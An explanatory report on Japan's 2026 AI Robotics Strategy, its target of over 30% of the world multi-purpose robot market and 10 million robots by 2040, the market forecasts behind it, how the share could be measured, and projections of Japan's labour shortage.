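# Japan's target of 30% of the global physical AI market by 2040

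## What Japan announced in 2026

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the real world and acts in it through a machine, such as a robot. In March 2026 the Japanese government set a national target for the country's industry to hold more than 30% of the world market for AI-equipped, multi-purpose robots by 2040, a share worth about 20 trillion yen (about 127 billion US dollars at that month's exchange rate). The target appears in Japan's AI Robotics Strategy, which runs just over twenty pages, plus an annex of plans for individual industries. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) led the drafting, and from the start its main reason for the strategy was a shortage of workers.

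### From taught arms to physical AI

Industrial robots are factory machines, usually jointed arms, and most have so far worked by teaching and playback. A technician guides the arm through a job, such as welding a car door, and the controller stores the positions so that the arm can repeat them precisely thousands of times. The door has to be in the same place every time, because the arm welds at the stored positions even if the door has moved. Someone therefore has to plan the process beforehand, build fixtures that hold each part in position, and teach the arm again when the product changes. The current version of the strategy, the Cabinet Secretariat's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), gives this cost and rigidity as the main reasons why robots have spread so little outside manufacturing.

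A robot with physical AI uses a model to decide how to move, instead of following a stored list of positions. Developers train the model on large amounts of data from real and simulated robots. As the robot works, the system uses readings from cameras and other sensors to estimate the state of the surroundings (recognition), choose the steps that lead to the goal (planning) and turn those steps into motion (action generation). Some recent models, called vision-language-action models, generate movements from camera images and a spoken or written instruction. If a door is ten centimetres further to the left, the image changes, and the robot's movements should change with it.

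In lecture slides from July, the Cabinet Office (2026) described this as a shift from having robots memorise actions to having them understand the world. The word "understand" overstates what robots can do now. In the strategy, the government lists the remaining obstacles as safety and reliability, long tasks, testing methods, and responsibility for accidents.

Since 2006, METI has defined a robot broadly, as an intelligent machine system with sensors, a control system and a drive system. Service robots are those that work outside manufacturing, in shops, warehouses, hospitals or care homes. In 2022, Japan had about 66% of the world market for industrial robots but under 12% of the market for service robots, according to METI's January 2026 slides, *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026).

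The target covers multi-purpose robots, which control themselves and can switch between jobs, rather than either of these markets as they stand. These robots may have two legs, four legs or wheels, and many can both move around and handle objects. Examples include humanoids and wheeled bases with an arm.

### How the target came about

In its annual economic policy paper in June 2025, the Cabinet called for a robot strategy by the end of the fiscal year in March 2026. METI set up a study group in August. In the group's founding paper, *AIロボティクス検討会の設置について* (2025), the ministry described a structural and chronic labour shortage and noted that robots had hardly spread beyond their traditional customers, such as the car and electronics industries. The group's ten members included the president of Kawasaki Heavy Industries, managers from the car-parts maker Denso and the robot maker Yaskawa, and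 Allison Okamura, a mechanical engineer at Stanford.

They met four times by the end of September, and METI published the resulting five-slide outline, *戦略の方向性の骨子* (2025), on 8 October. It contains no market share, yen amount or number of robots. In it, METI conceded that Japan had not properly foreseen how fast AI would advance and was trailing the United States and China. The outline also covered self-driving cars and drones, which are no longer in scope.

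The 30% figure came from the work of the Council for Japan's Growth Strategy, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi created and which first met on 10 November 2025 (Prime Minister's Office, *Council for Japan’s Growth Strategy*, 2025). Ministers, business leaders, economists and the head of the trade union confederation sit on the council, which identifies where the state and private companies should invest together. On 10 March 2026 it designated 61 goods and technologies in 17 fields for priority investment (Jiji Press, *Japan Picks 61 Goods, Techs for Priority Investment*, 2026), and the government presented draft investment roadmaps for 27 of them.

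Physical AI came first among the 27. In the Cabinet Secretariat's draft roadmap, *先行して検討を進めている主要な製品・技術等の官民投資ロードマップ素案*, the government proposed to make Japan a "third pole" beside the United States and China, with more than 30% of the world market for AI robots and 20 trillion yen by 2040. The draft left the boxes for the amount, timing and economic effect of investment empty, with a note that the entries would follow.

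Seisanzai Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026), a trade-press report of the meeting, correctly called all this a draft. DIGITIMES's *Japan targets JPY40 trillion in domestic semiconductor sales by 2040* appeared before the council met and relied on the newspaper Nikkei. It described the target as a share of the "global physical AI market", a looser phrase than the government's own.

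The council spent 45 minutes on all 17 fields and the accompanying economic modelling. The minutes, *第３回日本成長戦略会議議事要旨* (Cabinet Secretariat, 2026), suggest that some members were dissatisfied. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor of public policy at the University of Tokyo, said that he could not see an overall strategy in the drafts, or a clear enough path to making Japan less dependent on other countries and other countries more dependent on Japan. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the same university, warned that there was no point in repeating efforts that had failed over ten or twenty years, and asked for an account of why they had failed. Both were speaking about the whole programme, but Matsuo's warning fits robots fairly well, since the government had already issued robot strategies in 2015 and 2019.

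The target became policy on 26 March, sixteen days after that meeting, when a conference of officials from across the ministries approved the strategy without objection in a half-hour session. This first version, the Cabinet Secretariat's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), has the same share and sum as the council's draft, but the officials applied them to multi-purpose robots. They left self-driving cars and drones outside the strategy's direct scope because, they said, markets, technology and rules differ too much between these fields. They also acknowledged that they had put the roadmap together in a short time and would revise it in the spring.

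They did so on 27 May. The main public announcement came on 30 June, when METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, presented the revised strategy to the press, including its figure of about 10 million robots by 2040 (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)*, 2026). He also named the company Noetra and the research institute AIST as leaders of a project to build a Japanese AI model.

Six days earlier, the growth council had met jointly with the government's economic and fiscal council. Toshihiro Nagahama (永濱, 2026), who attended as a member, explained in *経済財政諮問会議（2026 年 6 月 24 日）解説* that the meeting papers still included the target of more than 30% by 2040, now as part of a plan for over 370 trillion yen of public and private investment across all fields. The figure of 10 million robots was still current at the end of September, when Udinmwen (2026) reported on it in *Japan desperately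 wants 10 million AI robots by 2040*.

### The three goals

The market share target is the first of the strategy's three goals. Under the heading of international competitiveness, the government expects the world market for multi-purpose robots to reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040 and wants Japan to match the United States and China in that market. To do so, it plans to strengthen the entire supply chain, from research and design through mass production to maintenance.

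The government accepts that Japan started late in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, where success has depended on computing power and text from the web. It thinks the 30% target is possible because it expects success in physical AI to depend more on fitting model, hardware, control and safety together and on improving the result in the workplace, where it says Japanese firms have long experience and good data. This argument has some merit, but earlier in the same document the government admits that Japan lags in designing AI and robots as one system, which is very close to the skill it is counting on.

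The second goal is to put robots to work in Japan before other countries deploy them. Since May, the target has been about 10 million AI robots by 2040. Robots in use are meant to produce data and practical know-how that developers can use to improve the models. Better models should then make robots cheaper and more capable, so that more customers buy them. The government wants this to break a deadlock in which manufacturers will not invest in mass production without demand, and demand stays low because small production runs keep robots expensive.

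The third goal is growth with social benefit. It includes maintaining understaffed services such as care, construction, logistics and waste disposal; raising productivity and saving energy in factories; and keeping key software and parts under Japanese control. The government set no numerical targets for these aims, so nobody will be able to say in 2040 whether Japan achieved them.

The first two goals support each other in theory, but Japan could meet one without the other. The deployment goal doesn't specify where the robots come from, so if Japanese hospitals and warehouses used mostly Chinese machines, the country could reach 10 million robots and still fall far short of the 30% share. Japan could also export strongly while its home market grew slowly, but that is unlikely if the government is right to expect the home market to supply the data.

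### What changed between March and May

In March, only the global market share goal had a figure. The May revision added one for the deployment goal and made several smaller changes.

| | Text of 26 March | Text of 27 May |
|---|---|---|
| World market by 2040 | More than 30%, 20 trillion yen | The same |
| AI robots in Japan by 2040 | No total | About 10 million |
| Fields in the roadmap | 16 | 18 |
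| Public demand to draw on | Disaster response, construction, defence | The same, plus research and development |
| Safety certification | A scheme to consider | A scheme to set up, with a link to subsidies |
| Next change to the roadmap | Spring 2026 | "As needed" |

The two new fields are medical care, and food service together with food manufacturing. The Cabinet Secretariat's minutes of the May meeting, *【議事要旨】第３回 AI ロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議* (2026), record difficulties in both. The health ministry's representative called medical care a field with large technical and regulatory problems and promised only step-by-step progress. The agriculture ministry's representative said that restaurants and food plants already had some automation but still lacked machines that can do several jobs.

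The change on safety may matter more in practice than the extra fields. After promising in March to consider certification, officials promised in May to build a certification scheme and to consider making certification a condition of public support for companies buying robots.

### Who decided, and what kind of promise it is

Press reports tend to wrongly credit METI with the whole plan. TechNews' *因應缺工 日本政府新目標* (2026), for instance, presented the 10 million robots as a new METI goal. The mistake is understandable, since Akazawa spoke of "our AI Robotics Strategy", METI ran the expert panel that wrote the draft, and a METI official presented the text at both deciding meetings.

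The decision, however, lay with the inter-ministerial conference. Wataru Sakata, an assistant chief cabinet secretary, chairs it, which places it in the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that coordinates the ministries for the prime minister. The head of METI's manufacturing bureau is vice-chair. The 26 March meeting included officials responsible for policing, fire services, education, health, agriculture, transport, the environment and defence, among others. So many ministries are involved because METI can subsidise a robot maker but can't decide what a robot may do in a care home or on a building site. Other ministries set those rules, and they would have to change them or buy the machines.

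No minister sits on the conference, which adopted a policy goal rather than a law. Sakata called the strategy a common guideline for the ministries, according to the minutes, the Cabinet Secretariat's *【議事要旨】第２回 AI ロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議* (2026). The strategy's main text does not require any company to make or buy a robot, and it sets no consequence for falling short of 30% in 2040. The target's effect depends on how ministries act on it in their budgets, purchases and regulations.

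Sakata also told the ministries that the conference would follow up on the roadmap every fiscal year. In January METI had planned to update the roadmap every year too, but under the May text the government will revise it only when developments in technology and deployment justify it. The first follow-up should therefore come by the end of March 2027, unless officials count the May revision as this fiscal year's follow-up.

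That review will be more useful for the target for robots in Japan than for the world share target. Many fields in the roadmap have figures for 2030 as well as 2040, so the conference can see fairly early whether a field is falling behind. The main text of the strategy gives a world share figure only for 2040, so officials who want to know in 2030 whether Japan is on course for 30% will first have to work out an interim benchmark.

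## Which market the 30% refers to and how to measure it

The 30% target refers to the market for multi-purpose robots, which is still tiny, and Japan has to build most of that share from almost nothing. Japan's often-quoted 70% share is of a different market, industrial robots, so the target does not mean that Japan plans to shrink from 70% to 30%.

The strategy does not directly cover self-driving cars and drones, but the growth council's plan includes them. In the July draft, the Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026), the government also wants to win markets for self-driving cars, autonomous drones and factory automation, but it applies the 30% and 20 trillion yen figures only to AI robots.

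The 30% target refers to the robot market, so "30% of the physical AI market" is the wrong description. Physical AI is a broader category that Mizuho Bank (2026) says includes self-driving cars, and the July draft cites Nvidia's view that it could be a $50 trillion market by 2050. According to Cabinet Secretariat minutes, a METI official said robots were chosen because they are an especially promising use of physical AI. The July draft adds that robots were also a practical choice because many market forecasts exist for them.

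The multi-purpose category has no clear boundary. In slides for its study group, *AIロボティクス検討会 参考資料* (2025), METI treated the wheeled carriers that move goods around warehouses as a type of multi-purpose robot, although many of them do only that one job. But the note to the market chart in the same slides lists only humanoids, four-legged robots and mobile manipulators (moving bases with arms). Factory arms bolted to the floor are another doubtful case. A modern AI model may let them switch between jobs, but they can't move around, and the July draft lists factory automation separately. Japanese firms are strongest in these arms, so counting them could raise Japan's share considerably.

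### The 60 trillion yen forecast

The government's figure of 60 trillion yen for the world market in 2040 comes from the consulting firm McKinsey's June 2025 article *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?*, which estimates the market for general-purpose robots at about 370 billion dollars by 2040. METI named the article in its October 2025 slides but credited only McKinsey the following January, and the strategy later gave the number without a source.

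At METI's exchange rate of 150 yen to the dollar, the original dollar figure comes to 55.5 trillion yen, so "about 60 trillion" is a generous rounding. It may instead come from a newer estimate. *McKinsey warns of pilot purgatory as robotics market eyes $400 billion*, a DIGITIMES report on a May 2026 talk by a McKinsey consultant, has a headline figure of $400 billion, which is exactly 60 trillion yen at the same rate.

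The estimate is the base case among several scenarios. McKinsey assumed moderate progress in training data, hardware prices and integration, and steady acceptance by companies. Its list of what "you have to believe" is more demanding than "moderate" suggests. Batteries and power management have to improve enough to double the time a robot can work on its own, and robot hands have to become much cheaper and sturdier. McKinsey (2026) repeated the main assumptions in a July newsletter. A government target now depends on one scenario from one company, and METI did not publish what the other scenarios would mean for Japan.

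McKinsey's 370 billion dollars covers all general-purpose robots, and McKinsey treats multi-purpose robots as a subcategory of these. METI, however, labelled its chart "multi-purpose robots". METI's term may cover nearly the same machines as McKinsey's "general-purpose robots", but if the strategy's definition is closer to McKinsey's subcategory, the relevant market is smaller than 60 trillion yen.

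The regional split matters more for the target. McKinsey expects around half of the value to come from China and the rest from Europe and North America. It doesn't list Japan, which is awkward for a government that wants to deploy these robots before anyone else, although the analysts may have considered Japan too small to list. In October METI wrote that China would capture more than half of the market if current trends continued. McKinsey had modelled where customers would adopt robots, and METI's own footnote is about adoption in China, although METI's sentence sounds like a forecast of sales by Chinese companies.

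The difference is important because a Japanese company can, at least in principle, sell to a Chinese customer. If Chinese customers bought only Chinese robots, Japanese makers would need 20 trillion of the remaining 30 trillion yen, or two thirds of all sales outside China. If they won a tenth of the Chinese market, they would still need 57% of sales elsewhere. Without good access to Chinese customers, Japan would have to dominate the market everywhere else to reach 30%, even though the target sounds like a top-three position behind or beside China and the United States.

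The target's 30% share and its 20 trillion yen figure also don't quite match. Thirty per cent of a 60 trillion yen market is 18 trillion yen. To earn 20 trillion, Japan would need a third of that market, or 36% if the market is worth 55.5 trillion. Exchange rate changes can close or widen this gap even if Japan sells nothing more. At 180 yen to the dollar, 20 trillion yen would be 30% of McKinsey's 370 billion dollars, while at 120 it would be 45%.

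### Japan's 70% share and where it starts

METI's figures for existing robots, including Japan's 66% share of the industrial robot market in 2022, come from surveys by NEDO, the state agency that funds industrial research for the ministry. The strategy gives a newer figure of about 70% for 2024. These shares are high, but the market is small, worth 0.8 trillion yen in 2022. Even if Japanese makers had sold every industrial robot in the world that year, their sales would have been 4% of the 20 trillion yen the government wants in 2040.

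According to the newer survey, NEDO's *製品市場における日系企業の国際競争ポジション調査* (2026), Japanese companies had 75% of sales of arc-welding robots in 2024, 84% of SCARA robots (fast arms that work mostly in a horizontal plane) and 93% of the robots that handle silicon wafers in chip plants. These machines do a fixed job in a controlled place. Their makers know a lot about motors, precision and reliability, which should help with multi-purpose robots, but their customers have rarely needed a machine that can work in unfamiliar surroundings.

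Adding the industrial and service markets together gives a rough starting point:

| 2022 | World market | Japanese share | Japanese sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 800 billion yen | 65.9% | 527 billion yen |
| Service robots | 2,800 billion yen | 11.7% | 328 billion yen |
| Both | 3,600 billion yen | 24% | 855 billion yen |

The target is less modest than the six-point gap between Japan's 24% on this measure and 30% suggests. The 24% is Japan's share of today's robot business, so it can't be a baseline for a market that has hardly begun. Most of the industrial robots in the table are outside the target, and the service figure in METI's January slides includes drones, which the strategy excludes. Taking out drones would probably raise Japan's service share, since its makers are not prominent in that business, but taking out the fixed factory arms would lower its total share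 a great deal.

Japanese robot sales would have to grow by about 19% a year to go from 855 billion yen in 2022 to the target of 20 trillion yen in 2040. NEDO found that they grew by 5.0% a year between 2020 and 2024, while the world market grew by 9.0% and Chinese companies' sales by 17.2%. If Japanese sales grew by 5.0% a year from 2022, they would reach about 2.1 trillion yen by 2040, roughly a tenth of the target. At the Chinese companies' rate, they would reach about 15 trillion yen.

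NEDO's growth rates cover a mixed group of robots and robot parts, so they don't exactly match METI's two markets. If they are a fair guide, Japan's combined share fell from 24% in 2022 to about 22% in 2024. Slow growth in the early years also raises the rate needed later. If Japanese sales have grown 5% a year since 2022, they are now a little over 1 trillion yen and would have to grow 23% or 24% a year to meet the 2040 target.

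A more recent figure is better. The Japan Robot Association's *Orders, Production and Shipments of Manipulators and Robots by Applications* puts production in 2025 at 207,004 units worth 945 billion yen. The value was 21% higher than in 2024, slightly below the growth rate Japan would need every year for fifteen years.

The government seems to expect Japan to reach 30% through an almost new market that will take off around 2030, with Japanese firms in it early, rather than through today's products. NEDO's survey has only one line for that market, humanoid robots. Japanese companies had 85% of world sales in 2024, but that came to just 1.7 billion yen. The whole market was worth about 2 billion yen, enough to buy some 2,200 of the cheap humanoids that the Chinese company Unitree sells for around 900,000 yen each. By this measure, Japan was already far above 30% in the best-known kind of multi-purpose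 robot, in a year when METI believed the country was falling behind. A share of such a small market is almost meaningless, because one large order could change it completely.

### What 30% is worth under other forecasts

Other forecasts give very different figures, partly because they count different things. *Humanoid Robots at Work*, by the consulting firm Bain, gives a range of 38 billion to more than 200 billion dollars for humanoids alone by 2035. The Korean outlet Digital Today cites unnamed market research firms that expect the physical AI market to grow from 5 billion dollars in 2025 to 82.8 billion in 2034. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) gives the highest of the detailed forecasts, estimating that the humanoid market could pass 5 trillion dollars by 2050. That estimate includes supply chains, repair, maintenance and support, and the bank expects about a billion robots to be in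 use by then.

| Forecast | What it covers | Year | World market at 150 yen per dollar | 30% of that market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, low end | Humanoids | 2035 | 5.7 trillion yen | 1.7 trillion yen |
| Digital Today | Physical AI | 2034 | 12.4 trillion yen | 3.7 trillion yen |
| Bain, high end | Humanoids | 2035 | 30 trillion yen | 9 trillion yen |
| McKinsey, base case | General-purpose robots | 2040 | 55.5 trillion yen | 16.7 trillion yen |
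| Morgan Stanley | Humanoids, supply chains and upkeep | 2050 | 750 trillion yen | 225 trillion yen |

A 30% share could be worth anywhere from 1.7 trillion to 225 trillion yen, depending on which market estimate is used. Part of this range comes from the estimates being for different years, since a market that grows by a third every year more than quadruples in five years. Digital Today's figure is lower than McKinsey's, but it is for 2034 and assumes growth of about 37% a year. If that growth continued, the market would reach roughly 540 billion dollars in 2040, more than McKinsey forecasts. Growth of 28% a year after 2034 would be enough to match McKinsey's figure.

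Bain's low estimate is harder to reconcile with McKinsey's base case. A humanoid market of 38 billion dollars in 2035 would have to grow by nearly 60% a year to reach 370 billion in 2040, although other kinds of robot could supply part of the difference. From Bain's high estimate, 13% a year would be enough. McKinsey's base case, somewhere in the middle of the forecasts, is therefore a reasonable figure to plan with, but a market a fifth of that size would not be very surprising.

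If the market in 2040 were only as large as the 12.4 trillion yen in Digital Today's forecast for 2034, Japan could hold 30% of it and earn just 3.7 trillion yen. Even the whole market would be worth less than the 20 trillion yen Japan aims to earn. In the strategy, officials present the share and the sum as one achievement and don't explain which of them counts if the market is smaller than expected. The share is the better test of Japanese competitiveness, since Japanese companies have little control over the size of the world market, but the sum better shows whether robots have become a core industry, which is the reason for having the target.

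### Choices in the counting

The first choice is whether to measure Japan's share by sales value or by number of robots. METI's note to the McKinsey forecast projects that robot costs will fall to about 30,000 dollars in China and 40,000 in Europe and North America. If Japanese robots sold for 40,000 dollars and all others for 30,000, Japan could hold 30% of world sales with about 24% of the robots. Counting units would therefore make Japan look weaker. It would also count a small four-legged robot the same as a full-size humanoid, which is a good reason to prefer sales. But the government is relying on the data that robots in use produce, and for that the number of robots matters more than their price.

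Whoever measures the share must also decide whether to count robots alone or include parts, software and services. Japan is strong in robot parts. According to NEDO, Japanese companies had all sales of one class of precision reducer (the gearing that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong motion) in 2024 and 66% of another. Those sales are small for now, at 26 billion and 44 billion yen respectively, but they could grow much larger. McKinsey cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that reducers and a type of precision screw make up about a third of the materials cost of a typical humanoid.

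A Japanese company could earn a lot by selling parts for humanoids sold under Chinese or American brands. Whether these sales should count towards the 30% is debatable. Including them would reflect what Japan earns, but adding sales of parts to sales of finished robots counts the same gearbox twice, once when the robot maker buys it and again in the price of the robot. Counting value added, meaning each company's sales minus what it pays its suppliers, avoids this problem, but few companies publish that figure for robots alone.

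Software and services cause a similar problem. A hospital might pay one monthly fee that covers a robot, its repairs and updates to its AI model. A broad count like Morgan Stanley's would include the entire fee, but a narrow one would include only the part that pays for the machine. The government expects some of the profit to move into software. If most of it does, a hardware count could show Japan with 30% of a market that no longer earns much.

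Japan's current figures depend most on whether robots are counted by the maker's nationality or by where they are built. NEDO goes by nationality, so it counts a robot that a Japanese company builds in China as Japanese. In *Auto industry robotics installation jumps in Japan*, Leggett (2025) quotes the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's world body, which puts Japan at 38% of global robot production, compared with Japanese companies' 70% share by sales. Overseas factories probably explain much of the gap, although the two organisations may also differ in which robots they include and whether they measure units or value.

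Such differences in coverage can be large. JARA put production in 2024 at 781 billion yen, nearly as much as METI's figure for the entire world market in industrial robots in 2022. The market did not change that much in two years, so JARA must be counting more kinds of machine or counting them at a different stage.

### How a takeover could raise the share

If market share is measured by the owner's nationality, Japanese companies can also raise Japan's share by buying foreign ones. In October 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to buy the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss-based engineering company, for about 5.4 billion dollars. The companies planned to complete the sale in mid-to-late 2026, subject to regulatory approval. ABB builds its robots in Sweden, China and the United States. Under SoftBank, the same workers could make the same robots in the same factories, but a survey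 by owner's nationality would count all of those sales as Japanese instead of European.

In METI's 2022 figures, European companies had 16.1% of the industrial robot market, or about 129 billion yen. Even if all of that had been ABB's, the purchase would have raised Japan's share of industrial robots from 66% to 82%, and its share of the two markets together from 24% to about 27%. The actual increase in the industrial robot share would be smaller, because ABB has European competitors. If share were measured by place of production, the purchase would not change Japan's share.

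The immediate gain toward the 30% target would be smaller still, since ABB mostly sells fixed arms, which the strategy does not focus on. But in a young market with a few large companies, buying a successful humanoid maker in the late 2030s could lift Japan's share from well under 30% to well over it. The share could fall just as easily if a foreign company bought a leading Japanese start-up.

Counting the foreign output of Japanese-owned companies could be reasonable, since the profits would go to a Japanese owner, who might also bring engineers and production to Japan. But the strategy's third goal includes keeping the design, mass production and maintenance of robots in the country, so that Japan does not depend on foreign suppliers in a crisis. A factory in Michigan or Shanghai does little for that goal, whoever owns it. The government should therefore measure both the share held by Japanese-owned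 companies and the share produced in Japan. If the first is much larger in 2040, Japan will have succeeded more as an investor than as a manufacturer.

### No official measure so far

The government has not said how it will measure the 30%. The strategy has no data source for the share, no rule on whether parts or services count, and no definition of a Japanese robot. The July draft of the growth plan repeats the target but adds nothing about how to measure it.

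NEDO's survey is the obvious candidate because the agency has run it for more than ten years, the government already uses it for the 70% figure, and it covers sales by company nationality. If officials adopted it unchanged, takeovers would affect Japan's share, but the location of production would not. Officials would also have to change the survey's categories, because NEDO sorts many robots by their job, such as welding, painting or lifting patients, while the target is about robots that have no single job.

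The survey is also slow. NEDO published its overview of the 2024 figures in September 2026. At that pace, the 2030 result would arrive in autumn 2032 and the 2040 result in autumn 2042. An earlier check would require faster data from the companies themselves and a market definition that officials settle before they know which one gives Japan a higher share.

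## The labour shortage the robots are meant to fill

Japan's population is falling faster than before. Census officials counted 122,972,528 people in October 2025, 3.2 million fewer than in 2020, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026). The Statistics Bureau's *人口推計* (2026) shows that the population had fallen to about 122.68 million by August 2026. In March 2026, the month of the bureau's latest detailed figures, 73.29 million people, or 59.7% of the population, were of working age (15 to 64).

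Yet about 69.0 million people were at work in October 2026, the most since comparable records began in 1953, according to 日本時事新聞's *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多* (2026). Unemployment was 2.4%, and employers had 119 openings for every 100 job seekers (Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026)). On these averages, the labour market is tight but hardly in crisis.

The shortage varies widely between jobs. 日本時事新聞 reported in October that in August there were 8.25 openings per job seeker for work on building frames and 3.89 for care work, but only 0.29 for general clerical work. These ratios cover only people and vacancies registered at public job centres. Factories seem to be less short of workers than care homes. The labour bureau in Kumamoto, a southern prefecture, lists 1.24 openings per job seeker for production workers and 3.07 for care workers in its July 2026 table.

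The case for 10 million robots depends mostly on projections, because most of the shortage the government is planning for has not arrived yet. The working-age population shrank by 0.36% in the year to March 2026, while METI expects an average decline of about 1% a year until 2040.

### What the projections for 2040 expect

METI currently expects the number of workers to fall from about 67 million in 2022 to 63 million in 2040, but it does not expect a large overall shortage. It finalised this estimate in March 2026 and presented it again in June in *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026).

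METI calculated the mismatch as the difference between labour demand and supply, which it estimated separately. For demand, it took the number of workers each industry would employ in 2040 from an economic model built with RIETI, a government research institute. It divided these workers among occupations, regions and education levels, mainly by extending past trends, and adjusted for the share of working time in each occupation that AI and robots could take over. For supply, it combined population projections with expected employment rates by age and prefecture, and extended past trends in education and choice of job.

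METI optimistically assumes that yearly domestic investment will reach 200 trillion yen in 2040, almost twice the 2024 level, and that the economy will grow by 1.7% a year after inflation. In its alternative case, without active industrial policy, growth is only 0.1% a year, but METI gives the breakdown by occupation only for the optimistic case. It also assumes that AI, robots and better-trained workers will save the equivalent of about 2 million workers, so robots are already part of the reason METI finds no large shortage.

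Other forecasters expect a far larger gap. The Recruit Works Institute, the research arm of a large recruitment company, estimated in 2023 that Japan would be short about 11 million workers in 2040. It warned in *未来予測2040 労働供給制約社会がやってくる* that the country might be unable to supply the labour that everyday life depends on. It assumed that demand for labour would stay roughly flat while supply fell to about 58 million, and it treated automation as a remedy instead of including it in the forecast. Matsuoka and Hayakawa of the Nomura Research Institute also arrived at about 11 million in *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計* (2026), with the worst shortages in essential services and outside the big cities.

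Assumptions about the spread of AI can turn a forecast labour shortage into a surplus. In *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* (2026), Takuya Hoshino of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute scored how much of each occupation's work AI could replace and combined the scores with a labour forecast. He found that Japan would be 15.7 million workers short by 2050 if AI did not spread, but would have 13.4 million too many if both software and physical AI did.

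| Projection | Year | Treatment of AI and robots | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METI, revised | 2040 | Included, with high investment | No large shortage |
| Recruit Works | 2040 | Left out as a possible remedy | 11 million short |
| Hoshino, no spread of AI | 2050 | Left out | 15.7 million short |
| Hoshino, software and physical AI | 2050 | Included, widely used | 13.4 million too many |

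The projections differ partly because of automation and partly because of the size of the workforce they are based on. METI's figure for labour supply in 2040 is about 5 million higher than Recruit Works', a difference equal to roughly half of the 11 million gap. Record employment in 2026 makes METI's figure look more plausible, but it is weak evidence of what will happen once the working-age population shrinks faster.

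METI's result also depends partly on its method. Its shortages of 1.81 million professionals and 2.60 million field workers add up to almost the same number as its surplus of 4.37 million clerks, so the model seems to balance total demand with total supply. This makes the estimate more useful for identifying where workers will be short than for judging whether Japan as a whole will have enough.

### Too many clerks and too few production workers

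METI's field workers are people in production, construction, services and similar manual jobs. The estimate for them does not fit the usual picture of a country short of carers and drivers:

| Group in 2040 | Needed | Available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 10.39 million | 14.76 million | 4.37 million too many |
| Production workers | 7.31 million | 5.25 million | 2.06 million too few |
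| Other field workers | 25.52 million | 24.98 million | 0.54 million too few |
| People who can apply AI and robots | 7.82 million | 4.43 million | 3.39 million too few |

Production workers make up about four fifths of the shortage of field workers. Manufacturing is short 2.56 million field workers, and farming, forestry and fishing are short 1.10 million. But transport and postal services have 260,000 more than they need, and hotels and restaurants have 120,000 more. METI doesn't list health and care separately, but subtracting the listed industries from the total shows that all the others combined have a surplus of about a million field workers.

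In METI's figures, the largest labour shortage is on production lines, where Japan already uses robots heavily. This is awkward for the strategy, which aims to spread robots beyond the factory.

By contrast, figures from other ministries suggest possible shortages. In 2024 the health ministry projected that Japan would need about 2.72 million care workers in fiscal 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in fiscal 2022. The government has also warned that, without countermeasures, Japan could lack about 34% of the freight capacity it needs by fiscal 2030, partly because the law has limited drivers' overtime since 2024.

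These figures do not directly contradict METI's. The health ministry compares future need with the present workforce, so 570,000 is the number of workers care providers must add, some of whom will come anyway. METI projects the supply of workers from past trends, so if people have been moving into care, it assumes that more will follow. That assumption is fairly generous, given how hard care homes already find it to recruit. The transport warning describes what happens in 2030 if nobody acts, while METI assumes ten more years of investment and automation.

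METI's first estimate, *2040年の産業構造・就業構造の推計* (2025), projected a surplus of 2.14 million clerks and a shortage of 2.81 million production workers in 2040. Less than a year later, METI doubled its estimate of the surplus and cut its estimate of the shortage by more than a quarter, after adding regional trends and looking more closely at what AI and robots could do in each occupation. Estimates that change this much in a year are a weak basis for deciding how many robots a particular industry will need in 2040.

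The pattern of too many clerical workers and too few manual workers is more reliable than the exact numbers. It matches today's vacancies and Hoshino's findings. His scenario with software AI alone has 8.2 million surplus workers and 5.5 million unfilled jobs, with shortages in care, construction, cooking, driving and cleaning. Software AI worsens the imbalance because it replaces clerical workers, who are already in surplus. This is a good argument for robots in particular, since software alone cannot lift a patient or lay bricks.

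### What 10 million robots could replace

The 10 million robots can be converted into workers with a simple formula: multiply the number of robots by the hours each one works in a year and by the share of a person's work it does in an hour, then divide by the hours a person works in a year. METI's first version implies about 1,500 hours per worker in 2040. (Its projected GDP of 975 trillion yen, divided by 10,260 yen of output per hour, gives 95 billion hours, shared among 63 million workers.)

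METI's estimates by occupation are a starting point for the share of work a robot could take over. The ministry expects AI and robots to take over 16% of the working time of people who carry goods, or 48% if the technology advances faster. The example assumes that each of the 10 million robots does physical work beside one person and takes over that share of the person's job, although some would do easier or harder jobs than carrying.

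| Hours per robot per year | Share of a person's work done | Labour saved by 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (one shift) | 16% | 1.6 million workers |
| 1,500 (one shift) | 48% | 4.8 million workers |
| 3,000 (two shifts) | 48% | 9.6 million workers |
| 3,000 (two shifts) | 60% | 12 million workers |

The last row matches the figure in the Cabinet Office's July slides. Citing a January 2025 report by Mizuho Research & Technologies, officials wrote that robots, self-driving and AI could cut working time by 17.2% on average, equivalent to the work of about 12 million people. The same slide puts productivity growth at 1.3% a year. At that rate, cutting working time by 17.2% would take about fifteen years, so the figure is probably for around 2040.

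The 12 million includes work done by software alone, so 10 million robots would not account for all of it. METI expects Japan to need 10.4 million clerks in 2040, nearly 5 million fewer than the 15.3 million it would need without generative AI. If Mizuho's estimate includes a similar saving in office work, robots and self-driving vehicles together would account for perhaps 7 million.

Even that would be demanding, because each of the 10 million robots would have to do 70% of a person's job to do the work of 7 million people on a single shift. Running two shifts would halve that share, but the humanoids listed in the Cabinet Office's slides run for only about two to five hours on a charge. Operators would need to swap batteries or keep spare robots, which would also count towards the 10 million.

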